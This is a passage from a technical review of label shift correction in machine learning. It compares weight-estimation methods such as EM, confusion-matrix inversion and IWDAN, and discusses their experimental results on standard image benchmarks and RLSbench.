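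On the three medical datasets described earlier, where one class made up 20% of the target, the estimates of its share were:

| Dataset | EM | Confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% |

Classifiers corrected with the EM estimates were 0.6 to 3.4 percentage points less accurate than those corrected with the true proportions. EM also did better than the confusion matrix on the artificial data. But the comparison was probably unfair to the confusion matrix, because Saerens and colleagues computed it on the same examples they had used to train the networks. A network is usually more accurate on its training examples than on new ones. If the rule that follows the sign had looked perfect in the source, the equations would have put the sickness rate at 26%, the same as the rule's share of positive predictions.

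### How the two methods are related

EM needs calibrated probabilities. Suppose a network gives patients with the sign a 95% chance of sickness and those without it a 5% chance, when the true figures in the source data are 80% and 20%. EM then converges to a sickness rate of 23.3%. The confusion-matrix method uses only the network's decisions, which are unchanged, so it still gives 10%.

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows that the two methods are closely related. One crude way to calibrate the network is to find the share of patients it labels sick in the source data who really are sick, and assign that probability to every patient it labels sick. Here that restores 80% and 20%, and EM then also gives 10%. The confusion-matrix method is roughly EM after this crude calibration. With a good calibration method and an invertible confusion matrix,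 EM converges on the true proportions as the amount of data grows.

The confusion matrix method discards information whenever patients with the same predicted label differ in how likely they are to be sick. In the earlier example of a normally distributed measurement, with 100 target patients of whom about 10% are sick, counting those above 0 gives an estimate with a standard error of 6.1 percentage points. EM uses the whole measurement, and its standard error is about 4.7 points if its probabilities are right. Matching that with the confusion matrix would take about 70% more patients. An analyst should therefore prefer EM if they trust the calibration, but otherwise has good reason to prefer the confusion matrix.

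### Starting with the confident cases

LEIP, a method from Zhang and colleagues, counts predicted labels instead of averaging probabilities. It starts with the target examples the classifier is most confident about, then works through the rest in order of decreasing confidence. For each remaining example, it corrects the probabilities using the proportions counted so far, picks the most probable label and adds it to the count. A final pass relabels every example using the finished proportions. Because LEIP counts only the most probable label at each step, it can tolerate some errors in the probabilities that would distort EM's estimates.

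Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives the average squared error of the estimated weights, in thousandths, under severe label shift with 2,500 held-out images. The confusion-matrix version also shrinks its weights towards 1.

| Calibration | Confusion matrix | EM | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
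| Temperature scaling | 5.0 | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| Temperature scaling plus a constant for each class | 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| A separate factor and constant for each class | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

With the two best calibration methods, LEIP did better than EM at every shift size and number of held-out images, both here and on handwritten digits. Without good calibration, the confusion matrix method did far better under severe shift. On the digits, LEIP did slightly worse than EM when temperature scaling was the only calibration.

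LEIP assumes an accurate classifier because counting predicted labels works only if few examples are ambiguous. In the screening example, the classifier labels everyone who has the sign as sick and everyone else as healthy, which gives proportions of 26% sick and 74% healthy. Correcting the classifier with those proportions doesn't change any label, so the estimate stays at 26%.

Better weights also barely improved the classifiers. Under severe shift, correcting the probabilities raised accuracy slightly but clearly lowered the average recall across classes. Under milder shifts, accuracy hardly changed. This fits the earlier point that class weights are meant to improve overall accuracy, which can conflict with treating every class equally.

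### How uncertain are the weights?

A single estimate conceals how far off it might be. Li and colleagues start by calculating a confidence interval for every entry of C and μ. A set of weights is then plausible if it solves Cw = μ for some values inside those intervals. Because weights cannot be negative, this is the same as two groups of inequalities:

(upper limits of C) × w ≥ lower limits of μ

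(lower limits of C) × w ≤ upper limits of μ

Finding the smallest and largest plausible value of each weight is then a linear programme, which computers solve quickly. Suppose the clinic knows C exactly, and its interval for the share of target patients with the sign is 23% to 29%. The weight for the sick then lies between 0.1 and 0.3, which means that 5% to 15% of target patients are sick. The weight for the healthy lies between 1.7 and 1.9.

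The two weights are also linked. If the first is 0.1, the second must be 1.9, so it cannot be 1.7. Keeping track of such links excludes most of the combinations that the separate ranges would allow. An earlier method solved the equations step by step with intervals in place of numbers, which loses the links and widens the result. Li and colleagues prove that their intervals are never wider than those of the earlier method. In simulations with 200 or more classes, the older intervals were typically about 1,900 times as wide as theirs.

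These guarantees assume that label shift holds exactly. Li and colleagues also tested a case where it probably doesn't, training on street images from Singapore and using Boston as the target. Label sets meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time did so less often, even with the true class weights. Sets that allowed for every plausible weight did reach 90%, but only because the intervals for the weights were wide enough to make up for some of the violation. Those intervals narrow as the sample grows, so more data could make the sets less reliable.

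### When the label is a number

If the label is a number, such as the size of an insurance claim, there are infinitely many weights to estimate. Tasche extends EM to this case. Let h(x) = q(x) / p(x) be the observed change in the frequency of each input, and let gₙ(y) be the current guess at q(y) / p(y). Each round has two steps:

hₙ(x) = average of gₙ(Y) over source examples with input x

gₙ₊₁(y) = gₙ(y) × average of h(X) / hₙ(X) over source examples with label y

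The first step calculates the distribution of inputs implied by the current guess of the label proportions. The second raises the weight of labels whose inputs are more common in the target than the guess implies. Tasche proves, under mild conditions, that the fit to the target's inputs never gets worse from one round to the next. The fit may never become perfect, though. For example, if each of two classes has a bell-shaped distribution and the target has three peaks, no mixture of the two can match it.

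A perfect fit can also fail to identify the label proportions. Suppose the sign appears in 20% of healthy patients, 50% of mild cases and 80% of severe ones. If 26% of patients in the target have the sign, the target could be 80% healthy and 20% mild, or 90% healthy and 10% severe. One frequency cannot determine two unknown proportions, let alone the whole curve needed for a numerical label.

Tasche demonstrates this with a label that is normally distributed in the source and a feature with two values. One value occurs in about 16% of the source and 40% of the target.

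| Starting distribution (mean, spread) | Rounds | Final frequency of the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (0, 1) | 42 | 39.992% |
| Normal (1, 0.8) | 52 | 39.989% |
| Normal (−0.5, 1.5) | 25 | 39.995% |

All three runs match the target almost exactly, but they end with clearly different label distributions. Tasche suggests starting from the source's label distribution, as in the first row. This is a sensible convention, but the data support it no more than the other two starting points. To learn how common very large claims have become, an insurer would need more informative inputs or some labels.

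### Proportions that keep changing

So far the target has been a fixed population, but a disease can spread while the clinic is still collecting data. Lipton and colleagues point out the resulting trade-off, which is that using data from a longer period makes the estimate less noisy but more out of date. Suppose the sickness rate has risen by one percentage point a week to 30%, and the clinic sees 100 patients a week. An estimate from the sign in the latest week has a standard error of about 8 points. Using the last five weeks lowers this to 3.6 points, but the estimate is 2 points too low on average because it includes patients from earlier weeks, when the rate was lower. Using 20 weeks lowers the standard error to below 2 points, but the estimate is 9.5 points too low on average.

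Researchers call this setting online label shift, or online generalized label shift when the assumption is GLS. *Online Feature Updates Improve Online (Generalized) Label Shift Adaptation* (2024) covers both forms. It adds a step to existing online methods that updates the feature extractor on the incoming inputs. The updates use self-supervised learning, in which a network trains on tasks that need no human labels, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. They improved on the existing methods by about as much as those methods improved on not adapting at all, and the gain held across datasets and types of self-supervised task. This suggests that the features can limit an online method as much as the label proportions do. But changing the features also changes the classifier's errors, so the analyst has to measure C again on source data after each update.

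### What an analyst can check

If GLS holds and C is invertible, the label proportions have changed if and only if the frequencies of the predicted labels have. Lipton and colleagues therefore test for a shift by comparing predictions in the two domains. Saerens and colleagues use a likelihood-ratio test to check whether the EM estimate explains the target inputs significantly better than the source proportions do. On their artificial data, the test detected every real shift in all ten repetitions and raised no false alarms. Both groups suggest correcting the classifier only after a significant result, since a needless correction adds noise. On the artificial data, a needless correction lowered accuracy only slightly, from 87.0% to 86.9%.

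These tests assume GLS. To check that assumption, the analyst can apply the estimated weights to the source data and compare the distribution of its features Z with the target's. If the two differ by more than sampling error can explain, GLS does not hold for those features. The comparison has to use Z because GLS allows other parts of the input, such as the scanner type, to change.

With the sign alone, the check has almost no power, because any frequency from 20% to 80% fits some sickness rate. A second symptom would help. Suppose fever occurs in 60% of the sick and 10% of the healthy in the source. In the earlier case, where 20% of target patients are sick but only half of them have the sign, the sign gives an estimated sickness rate of 10%. Fever would give 20% if its frequency within each class were unchanged, and the disagreement would reveal the problem. But if fever had also become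 less common among the sick, at 35%, both symptoms would give the same wrong estimate of 10%. More features make such coincidences less likely but don't rule them out.

A match is even weaker evidence if the features were trained to produce it. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that if a classifier makes no errors on the source data and its features match the target under some set of weights, the estimation method returns those weights, whether or not they are correct. Features trained to match with every weight set to 1 would therefore appear to confirm that the label proportions had not changed.

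A few labelled target cases can resolve uncertainty that unlabelled data cannot. If a clinic confirms the diagnoses of 100 randomly chosen target patients, it can estimate the sickness rate with a standard error of about 3 points, without assuming GLS. The probability that more than 15 of them are sick is 4% if the true rate is 10%, and 87% if it is 20%. The clinic can also check the GLS assumption by looking for the sign in 20 confirmed cases. The probability of finding it in 12 or fewer is 3% if 80% of the sick still have the sign, and 87% if that share has fallen to 50%. At a sickness rate of 10%, however, the clinic must test about 200 patients to find 20 cases, so the number of tests needed depends on the rarest class.

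Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, use labels from both domains to estimate separately how far the inputs have moved and how far the labels given the inputs have changed. They pair each source example with nearby target examples, so the measures work even if the two sets of inputs do not overlap. The measures apply to learned representations as well as raw data. Under GLS, both will usually be above zero, because changed label proportions alter how often the sign appears and what it implies about the label. To test GLS this way, an analyst should compare the target with the reweighted source. With the true weights, both measures should be zero for Z, apart from estimation error.

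## How is a suitable representation learned?

GLS requires each class to have the same distribution of features in the source and the target. An analyst cannot train a network to meet this condition directly, because comparing the domains class by class needs target labels, which are unavailable. Existing methods either compare the features of all classes together or guess the target labels, and both can fail.

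### Matching the reweighted source

Tachet des Combes and colleagues start from the mixture identity behind weight estimation, which holds under GLS:

q(z) = Σ w(y) p(z, y)

Training adjusts g so that the distribution of target features matches that of the reweighted source features. This is marginal alignment, except that each source example is weighted by w(y).

A match doesn't always imply GLS, though. In the screening example, 26% of the reweighted source has the sign. The target would also show 26% if the sign appeared in 62% of its sick patients and 22% of its healthy ones, since 0.1 × 62% + 0.9 × 22% = 26%. GLS would not hold in that case, even though the weights would be right and the features would match.

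Matching is enough if, as Theorem 3.3 assumes, each class has its own region of feature space in both domains. If E is any part of the cat region, only cats fall in it, so it contains a share q(cat) p(E | cat) of the reweighted source and q(cat) q(E | cat) of the target. When the feature distributions match, these shares are equal, and dividing by q(cat) gives p(E | cat) = q(E | cat). The same argument works for every class, so GLS holds.

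The separate regions let the analyst use this result without knowing the true target proportions, although *Mapping conditional distributions for domain adaptation under generalized target shift* objects that it requires them. If the features match under any set of weights w̃, the cat region contains w̃(cat) p(cat) of the reweighted source and q(cat) of the target. These amounts must be equal, so w̃(cat) is the true weight. The more serious difficulty is that the result assumes the target's classes lie in the right regions, which nobody can check without target labels.

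### IWDAN step by step

The importance-weighted domain adversarial network (IWDAN) adds class weights to DANN. It has the same three parts: a feature extractor g, a classifier h and a discriminator d, where d(z) is the estimated probability that z comes from the source. All class weights start at 1. In each epoch, or pass through the source data, training goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of s labelled source examples and s target inputs, and compute their features, zᵢ for the source and z′ᵢ for the target.
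2. Train the discriminator to lower the loss −(1/s) Σ [w(yᵢ) log d(zᵢ) + log(1 − d(z′ᵢ))], and the feature extractor to raise it.
3. Train the classifier and the feature extractor to lower −(1/s) Σ log h(yᵢ | zᵢ) / (k p(yᵢ)), where h(yᵢ | zᵢ) is the predicted probability of the true label and k is the number of classes.
4. Add the predicted probabilities for each source example to the confusion matrix C, in the column for its true label. Add those for each target example to μ, the record of target predictions.
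5. After the last batch, turn C and μ into averages and solve for the weights under the constraints described earlier. The new weights are halfway between this solution and the old weights. Then reset C and μ to zero.

Solving for the weights adds little computation. With 65 classes, the program does this about 100 times, compared with tens of thousands of training steps. On the small office-object datasets, Tachet des Combes and colleagues updated the weights only once every 15 passes to get better estimates.

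Averaging the new weights with the old ones reduces noise but delays the correction. Even if every estimate in the screening example were exactly right, the weight for the sick would go from 1 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 as it approached 0.2. During the first epoch, IWDAN aligns the features just as DANN does.

For given features, the best discriminator outputs the reweighted source's density at z divided by the sum of that density and the target's. The table shows this output for a discriminator that sees only the sign S or only the scanner type B:

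| Feature | All weights 1 | True weights |
|---|---|---|
| S = 1 | 66% | 50% |
| S = 0 | 40% | 50% |
| B = 1 | 22% | 22% |
| B = 0 | 73% | 73% |

With the true weights, the sign S no longer helps predict which domain a patient comes from. The scanner type B still does, whatever the class weights, because 20% of both the sick and the healthy in the source have B = 1. Training therefore favors discarding B but not S, as GLS requires.

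Because the loss in step 3 counts every class equally, the classifier learns probabilities for a population in which all classes are equally common. To minimize target errors, an analyst should multiply these probabilities by the estimated target proportions q(y), rather than by w(y), and rescale them to sum to 1.

Step 4 measures C on the same examples used to train the network, which can distort the weights, as in the early experiments by Saerens and colleagues.

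### Other versions of the same idea

IWCDAN, the importance-weighted version of CDAN, changes only the discriminator's input, which is CDAN's table of features and predicted probabilities. The class weights remove the difference between the two domains' tables that is due to label shift alone.

IWJAN builds on joint adaptation networks, which measure the distance between domains with the maximum mean discrepancy. This compares the average similarity of examples within each domain with their similarity across domains. IWJAN weights the source examples:

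discrepancy² = average of w(yᵢ) w(yⱼ) k(zᵢ, zⱼ) + average of k(z′ᵢ, z′ⱼ) − 2 × average of w(yᵢ) k(zᵢ, z′ⱼ)

Here k is a similarity function, or kernel, that combines several layers of the network. One part of the network adjusts k to increase the discrepancy, while the feature extractor is trained to reduce it.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues say that all three methods share the classifier loss in step 3, but their appendix gives IWJAN a loss that also includes w(y). That version is hard to justify when the source is unbalanced. If cats make up 80% of the source and 50% of the target, dogs would count four times as much as cats, although the two are equally common in the target.

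### Moving the source onto the target

These methods are circular because the estimated weights are guaranteed to be correct only if the features already satisfy GLS, but aligning the features requires correct weights. One way to relax the GLS requirement is to let each class's feature distribution differ between domains and learn how it has shifted.

The 2013 work on generalized target shift used a location-scale map, which shifts and stretches each class's features. The map depends on the class, which is unknown in the target, so the method transforms the labelled source and trains a classifier on the result. *Mapping conditional distributions for domain adaptation under generalized target shift* criticizes this approach as inflexible and hard to scale. For example, 65 classes and 2,048 features would require 266,240 shifts and stretches in total.

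That paper's own method, OSTAR (Optimal Sample Transformation and Reweight), starts with a feature extractor trained on the source, or any suitable pretrained one, and keeps it fixed. It then trains one neural network, φ, to move the source features of all classes as little as possible while making them match the target features after reweighting. OSTAR measures this movement as the average squared distance that φ moves each class's features, summed over the classes. GLS is the special case in which the features don't have to move.

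Suppose one feature averages 0 for cats and 4 for dogs in the source, and both averages are 3 higher in the target:

| Where the map sends the source classes | Squared distance for cats | Squared distance for dogs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats to 3, dogs to 7 (correct) | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Cats to 7, dogs to 3 (swapped) | 49 | 1 | 50 |

The lower-cost map is the correct one, even though the target's cats, at 3, are closer to the source's dogs than to its cats. But if the target's cats averaged 5 and its dogs 1, the correct map would have a cost of 34 and the swapped one a cost of 2. OSTAR therefore assumes cyclical monotonicity, meaning that no other pairing of the classes has a lower total cost than the correct one. It also assumes that the source classes don't overlap, that each source class moves as a whole onto one target class, and that the target's class distributions are linearly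 independent. Under these assumptions, the solution is unique, pairs the classes correctly and recovers the true proportions.

Keeping the extractor fixed preserves whatever target information it captures, but φ cannot separate target classes that the extractor mixes up. An optional extension also updates the extractor, by rewarding confident predictions on the target and an even spread of predicted classes. The second reward can bias predictions under label shift. In the screening example, it would pull the predicted share of sick patients towards 50% when the true share is 10%.

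### Pairing clusters with classes

MARS (Match And Reweight Strategy), from *Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift*, estimates the target label proportions without a confusion matrix. It divides the target features into as many clusters as there are classes, then pairs each cluster with a different source class so that the total distance between pairs is as small as possible. Each cluster's share of the target features is the estimated proportion of its paired class. MARS repeats this estimate every ten training iterations. In between, it trains the network to reduce both the weighted classification loss and the Wasserstein distance between the reweighted source features and the target features.

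This estimate can be right even when the features of each class have shifted, if the clusters match the classes and cyclical monotonicity holds. Either condition can fail. For example, if pneumonia has a viral and a bacterial form that look different on a scan, the clustering may split it in two and merge two other diseases. According to the paper, one of its clustering methods, which fits a mixture of normal distributions, may do badly with many features or very rare classes.

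The paper also concludes that if cyclical monotonicity holds and the reweighted features match exactly, the features of each class must match too. The earlier case, in which the sign appears in 62% of the target's sick patients and 22% of its healthy ones, is a counterexample. There, the correct pairing of classes has the smallest total distance and the overall features match, but the features within each class don't. The proposition behind the claim compares whole classes with each other, whereas training compares all the features together, so mismatches in different classes can cancel out.

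### Using predicted labels

Another approach is to compare the domains class by class, using pseudo-labels in place of the missing target labels. A pseudo-label is the network's own prediction, treated as the true label.

Luo and Ren (2022), in *Generalized Label Shift Correction via Minimum Uncertainty Principle*, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Transfer uncertainty is doubt about which target class corresponds to which source class, and decision uncertainty comes from overlap between different classes. Their method minimizes

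weighted source loss + λ₁ Σ q(y) D²(source class y, target class y) − λ₂ Σ D²(source class y, source class y′)

where the last sum runs over pairs of different classes, D is a kernel distance between the features of two classes, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. The method estimates q(y) from the confusion matrix. A class with no members in the target gets a weight of zero, so it doesn't distort the alignment. Measuring D separately for each class would leave few examples per estimate, so the method estimates all the classes together.

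According to a theorem in the paper, the mapping with the largest total distance between classes also allows the lowest error. With three or more classes, whether this holds depends on how distance is measured. Suppose the features are numbers from 0 to 10, and D² is the squared difference between class averages. Placing three classes at 0, 0 and 10 makes two of them indistinguishable but gives a total of 200, while placing them at 0, 5 and 10 gives only 150. The classification loss reduces the risk of merging classes in this way, as do kernels that level off at large distances.

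Luo and Ren's 2024 kernel embedding-based correction algorithm (KECA) drops the term that pushes classes apart. It alternates between estimating the class weights from the confusion matrix and training the network to minimize the weighted source loss plus a kernel distance between matching classes. Because early pseudo-labels are unreliable, it first trains on source data alone for 40 epochs.

| Method | How it handles the missing target labels | Source of the class weights | Class weights in the classifier loss |
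|---|---|---|---|
| IWDAN | Matches the features of all classes together | Confusion matrix | No |
| OSTAR | Finds the smallest movement that matches them | Confusion matrix | Yes |
| MARS | Pairs target clusters with source classes | Cluster sizes | Yes |
| Minimum uncertainty | Uses predicted labels | Confusion matrix | Yes |
| KECA | Uses predicted labels | Confusion matrix | Yes |

The 2026 method for classes missing from one domain, described earlier, also relies on predicted labels.

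### When classes swap places

The most serious failure cannot be detected from the training losses. In the complete swap described earlier, the feature extractor gives target cats the features of source dogs and target dogs the features of source cats. Suppose again that cats make up 50% of the source and 75% of the target, and that the classifier makes no mistakes on the source.

The classifier then labels 25% of the target as cats and 75% as dogs. Dividing by the source proportions gives weights of 0.5 for cats and 1.5 for dogs, which are the true weights swapped. With these weights, 25% of the reweighted source falls in the cat region and 75% in the dog region, as in the target. The discriminator can do no better than chance and the source error is zero, so IWDAN's losses are as low as they would be for the correct solution, even though every target prediction is wrong. Pseudo-labels don't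 help either, because the classifier labels the target's cats as dogs, and those cats match the source's dogs perfectly.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues explain in Lemma 3.3 why the weights stay wrong. When the source error is zero, the confusion matrix is diagonal, and the estimated weight for each class is its share of the target predictions divided by p(y). If the features match under weights w̃, that share is w̃(y) p(y), so the estimate is again w̃(y). Re-estimating therefore leaves the weights unchanged, even if they are wrong.

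Estimating the weights makes this swap easier. Ordinary marginal alignment would rule it out, but when the source error is zero, the estimated weights adjust to whatever share of the target the network puts in each region. The discriminator can then detect only differences within a region.

Knowing the true weights would rule out the complete swap, but not every mistake. The network could still put all the target's dogs and two thirds of its cats in the cat region, and the remaining cats in the dog region. The cat and dog regions would then contain the correct shares of the target data, 75% and 25%, but half of the predictions would be wrong.

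Features can also match under wrong weights without any swap. In the screening example, suppose Z records only whether a patient has the sign or was scanned on the new scanner. The estimated sickness rate is then 87%, as calculated earlier, and Z matches the target perfectly under the corresponding weights. Here the classifier loss does favour the right representation, S, because the best source error is 20% with S and 26% with this Z.

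### Keeping the classes in place

Whether training reaches the right solution depends partly on where it starts. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that if the source error is zero and the predicted share of a class lies between its true share and the share implied by its current weight, the new estimate of the weight is at least as close to the true weight as the current one. In the example, the true share of cats is 75% and the initial weights imply 50%. If the network labels 65% of the target as cats, the estimated weight is 1.3, which is closer to the true weight of 1.5 than the initial weight of 1. If it labels only 40% as cats, the estimate is 0.8, which is further from the true weight than the initial one.

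In their experiments, this condition held for most classes, though not for all early in training. They say they do not fully understand how the weights evolve.

Training on the source first, as KECA does, makes a good starting point more likely. If the source classifier labels most of the target correctly, a complete swap of classes is unlikely, but similar classes can still be matched incorrectly. In a four-class test, Luo and Ren found that a version of KECA without class-by-class matching placed some buses with bicycles and cars.

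Small shifts also help, because they give the correct pairing the lowest transport cost. But *Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift* acknowledges that cyclical monotonicity cannot be checked after training on the source, because the check requires target labels.

A few target labels can reveal a complete swap, because a classifier with a 10% error rate would get five random examples all wrong only one time in 100,000. A swap between two of 65 equally common classes is harder to find, since 100 random examples would include only about three from those classes.

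The conditionally invariant components that Wu, Chen and colleagues studied can be used to check a network's target error without target labels. Suppose ear shape has the same distribution within each class across several labelled sources, and a simple rule based on it misclassifies 20% of cats and 20% of dogs. If this stability extends to the target, the rule's error there is also 20%, whatever the label proportions. The network's target error then differs from its rate of disagreement with the rule by at most 20 percentage points. A network that has swapped the classes disagrees with the rule on 80% of the target, so its error must be at least 60%. A perfect network disagrees on 20%, but that figure alone shows only that its error is at most 40%.

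## What have experiments shown?

Most tests of GLS correction use a few standard image collections and create the label shift by deleting examples. Each collection shows the same classes in several styles, so one style can be the source and another the target. For digits, the two styles are MNIST and USPS. The 4,652 pictures in Office-31 come from Amazon, a webcam and a digital camera. Office-Home has about 15,500 pictures, divided into art, clip art, product pictures and photographs. VisDA has about 152,000 computer-generated images and 55,000 real ones, in 12 classes.

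The classes in these collections are fairly balanced, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues unbalanced the source by keeping only 30% of the examples from the first half of the classes and all examples from the second half. Later papers did the same. If all classes start out equally common, the first half makes up 15/65 = 23% of the source but 50% of the target. The class weights are 2.17 for the first half and 0.65 for the second, and the total variation distance between the label proportions is 0.27.

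This is a moderate shift. The larger weight is 3.3 times the smaller one, so correcting the probabilities changes a decision only where the source odds between two classes are closer than 3.3 to 1. The recipe also removes 35% of the source data, so any loss of accuracy may come partly from fewer training examples.

### The first results

In their 2020 study, Tachet des Combes and colleagues first tested 100 digit tasks with random class proportions. They kept between 10% and 100% of each digit, in the MNIST source for half of the tasks and in the USPS target for the other half. IWDAN, which adds class weights to DANN, beat DANN on all 100 tasks, and IWCDAN beat CDAN on 94. The average gains were 6.55 and 2.25 percentage points, respectively. The gains grew with the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the source and target label proportions, which fits the theory that marginal alignment does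 more harm when the proportions differ more.

With the true class weights, the average gains were 8.14 and 2.81 points. Estimated weights therefore gave about 80% of those gains for both methods.

The next table gives target accuracy, in percent, on the collections with the 30% recipe. The last column gives IWDAN's gain over DANN, in percentage points, when the source is complete.

| Collection | No adaptation | DANN | IWDAN | IWDAN, true weights | Gain with complete source |
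|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 75.7 | 83.2 | 92.5 | 94.5 | 1.8 |
| VisDA | 49.0 | 52.9 | 60.2 | 62.1 | 1.6 |
| Office-31 | 75.7 | 76.2 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 1.2 |
| Office-Home | 51.3 | 51.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 | 2.7 |

Deleting source examples hardly changed the accuracy of the network without adaptation on two of the collections, which went from 77.2% to 75.7% on digits and from 48.4% to 49.0% on VisDA. DANN lost about ten points on digits and nine on VisDA. Much of IWDAN's gain over DANN therefore comes from recovering accuracy lost to marginal alignment, not to the label shift itself. IWDAN is still well worth using on these tasks, since it beats no adaptation by 6 to 17 points.

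Some losses don't show in the averages. On one digit task, IWDAN raised the share of correctly labelled 1s from 71% to 98% and of 3s from 63% to 88%, but the share for 7s fell from 94% to 82%, mostly because IWDAN mistook them for 9s. It had estimated the weight for 7s as 0.55, when the true value was 0.70. With the true weights, it labelled 93% of the 7s correctly. On the complete Office-31 collection, IWJAN scored lower than JAN in all five runs on two of the six tasks, by 0.8 and 1.4 points.

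### Which part of the correction does the work?

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also weighted the two losses separately, using the true class weights. On the digits with the 30% recipe, the accuracies were:

| Weighted losses | DANN | CDAN |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| Classifier loss only | 84.5% | 91.0% |
| Alignment loss only | 94.4% | 93.2% |
| Both | 94.5% | 94.8% |

For DANN, nearly all the gain comes from weighting the alignment loss, which keeps the target's extra 1s and 3s out of the regions of other digits. Once the features are right, weighting the classifier loss too adds almost nothing. Results are similar when estimated weights are used instead, with 92.48% accuracy when only the alignment loss is weighted and 92.54% when both losses are.

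The inverse source frequencies that weight this classifier loss are nearly proportional to w(y) here, because the target digits are roughly balanced.

Two effects described earlier could explain why the classifier weights do so little. Digits are rarely ambiguous, so the best decisions may hardly depend on the label proportions, and the effect of loss weights can fade when a network fits its training data. The ablation cannot separate these explanations because it did not test adjusting the outputs after training. CDAN, however, gains 2.8 points from the classifier weights alone. Its discriminator takes the predictions as input, so better predictions for rare digits may also improve the alignment, though this is a guess.

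### Adding class weights to conditional alignment

DANN is easy to improve on under label shift. Luo and Ren set a harder test by adding class weights to a network that already uses predicted target labels to align features class by class. On the 12 Office-Home tasks with the 30% recipe, accuracy was 64.9% with conditional alignment alone and 65.9% with full GLS correction.

They take the extra point as evidence that conditional alignment is insufficient. The gain does suggest this, but it is small compared with the effects of other design choices. On Office-31, for example, using a different kernel to measure the distance between classes changed accuracy by up to 1.5 points.

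Luo and Ren also varied the share of examples they kept. The table shows five of the nine settings for a reduced source:

| Share kept | Distance between label proportions | Conditional alignment | GLS correction | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.44 | 65.4% | 66.5% | 1.1 |
| 30% | 0.31 | 69.3% | 70.3% | 1.0 |
| 40% | 0.27 | 70.3% | 72.5% | 2.2 |
| 60% | 0.21 | 71.1% | 72.8% | 1.7 |
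| 90% | 0.19 | 71.4% | 72.8% | 1.4 |

Across all nine settings, the gain stays between 1.0 and 2.2 points. If class weights were correcting an error due to label shift, the gain should be largest at the top of the table, where the shift is most severe, but there it is among the smallest. Worse weight estimates under a severe shift might cancel some of the benefit, or the weights might help for a reason unrelated to the size of the shift. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because no setting has equal label proportions. Even at the bottom of the table, they differ by 0.19.

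It is also unclear which dataset the table describes. Luo and Ren refer to VisDA in the text but to Office-Home in the caption. The distances fit VisDA, where they are 0.19 for the complete dataset and 0.31 with the 30% recipe. But in a separate comparison on VisDA with that recipe, GLS correction reached 71.4%, not 70.3%. If both figures describe the same task, they differ by about as much as the gain in question.

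That comparison puts KECA, Luo and Ren's algorithm, ahead of older methods:

| Method | Office-Home | Office-31 | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 51.8% | 76.2% | 52.9% |
| MARS | 56.6% | 80.2% | 55.0% |
| IWDAN | 57.6% | 82.6% | 60.2% |
| OSTAR | 59.5% | 82.6% | 58.8% |
| IWCDAN | 61.2% | 83.9% | 65.8% |
| KECA | 65.9% | 86.8% | 71.4% |

KECA beats IWCDAN by 4.7 points on Office-Home, and would still beat it by 3.7 points without class weights. Most of the lead must come from something else, such as the class-by-class matching, the initial training on source data or the optimizer, which differs from the one in the 2020 study. Rankings of whole methods are therefore poor evidence of how much class weights help.

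### A wider benchmark

*RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) is a much larger comparison. It tests 13 adaptation methods on 14 datasets, including photographs, satellite images, tumour slides from different hospitals, online comments and hospital records. The datasets provide 56 pairs of domains. For each pair, Garg and colleagues used the original target proportions and four increasingly severe label shifts. With two random draws for each of these five settings, this makes 560 tasks. They trained more than 30,000 models.

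The name stands for "relaxed label shift", in which label proportions may change freely but the inputs within each class change only in a limited way. GLS instead requires an exact match within each class, but only for the representation.

*RLSbench* changes the target's label proportions and leaves the source alone, unlike the 2020 study, because an analyst can often curate the training data but has little control over the target. This also avoids confusing the effect of label shift with the effect of losing training data.

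When the label shift was small, most adaptation methods did better than a network trained only on source data. Under the most severe shift, nearly all of them did worse. These included methods without a discriminator, such as FixMatch, which trains on its own confident predictions, and BN-adapt, which only recomputes a network's normalization statistics on target inputs. On images, the one exception was Noisy Student, which also trains on its own predictions.

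Garg and colleagues then added two steps to each method:

1. Before each pass through the data, they sampled the source so that all classes were equally common, and did the same for the target using predicted labels.
2. After training, they estimated the target's label proportions and adjusted the classifier's probabilities to match.

These steps correspond to the two places where class weights can act. If both samples are truly balanced, aligning them no longer forces different classes together. The second step applies the Bayesian correction to the outputs, starting from balanced classes. Under large label shifts, the two steps often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points, and without a label shift they changed it by less than half a point.

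Balancing helped all the methods once the shift was large enough to matter. Adjusting the outputs also helped under severe shifts. When the label proportions had barely changed, however, it slightly hurt BN-adapt, Noisy Student and a third method, TENT, because the correction was noisy and there was little to correct.

IWDAN and IWCDAN improved on DANN and CDAN here too, but under severe shifts they often did worse than no adaptation. The two added steps improved DANN and CDAN much more than class weights had. These results are far less favorable to IWDAN and IWCDAN than the 2020 results. Several differences could explain this, including harsher shifts and a stronger baseline, since Garg and colleagues trained even the unadapted image networks on randomly altered copies of each picture. They also did not use target labels to decide when to stop training.

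No method did best on every type of data. With the added steps, FixMatch did best on images and CDAN did best on tabular data. On text, a network trained only on source data, with adjusted outputs, did best. So correcting the outputs can be worthwhile even when learning a new representation isn't.

### One change at a time

Real datasets usually differ in many ways at once, so Kharuk (2026), in *Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics*, used a toy simulation to introduce the changes separately. A network estimates the energy of a particle shower in the atmosphere from the signals at nine detectors. The label is the energy, so label shift means a change in the distribution of energies.

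The next table gives the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true energy distributions in the target, on an energy scale from 0 to 1. The best achievable value is about 0.003.

| What differs between the domains | No adaptation | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the recorded pulse | 0.055 | 0.005 |
| How fast the signal fades with distance | 0.143 | 0.014 |
| Distribution of energies | 0.003 | 0.009 |
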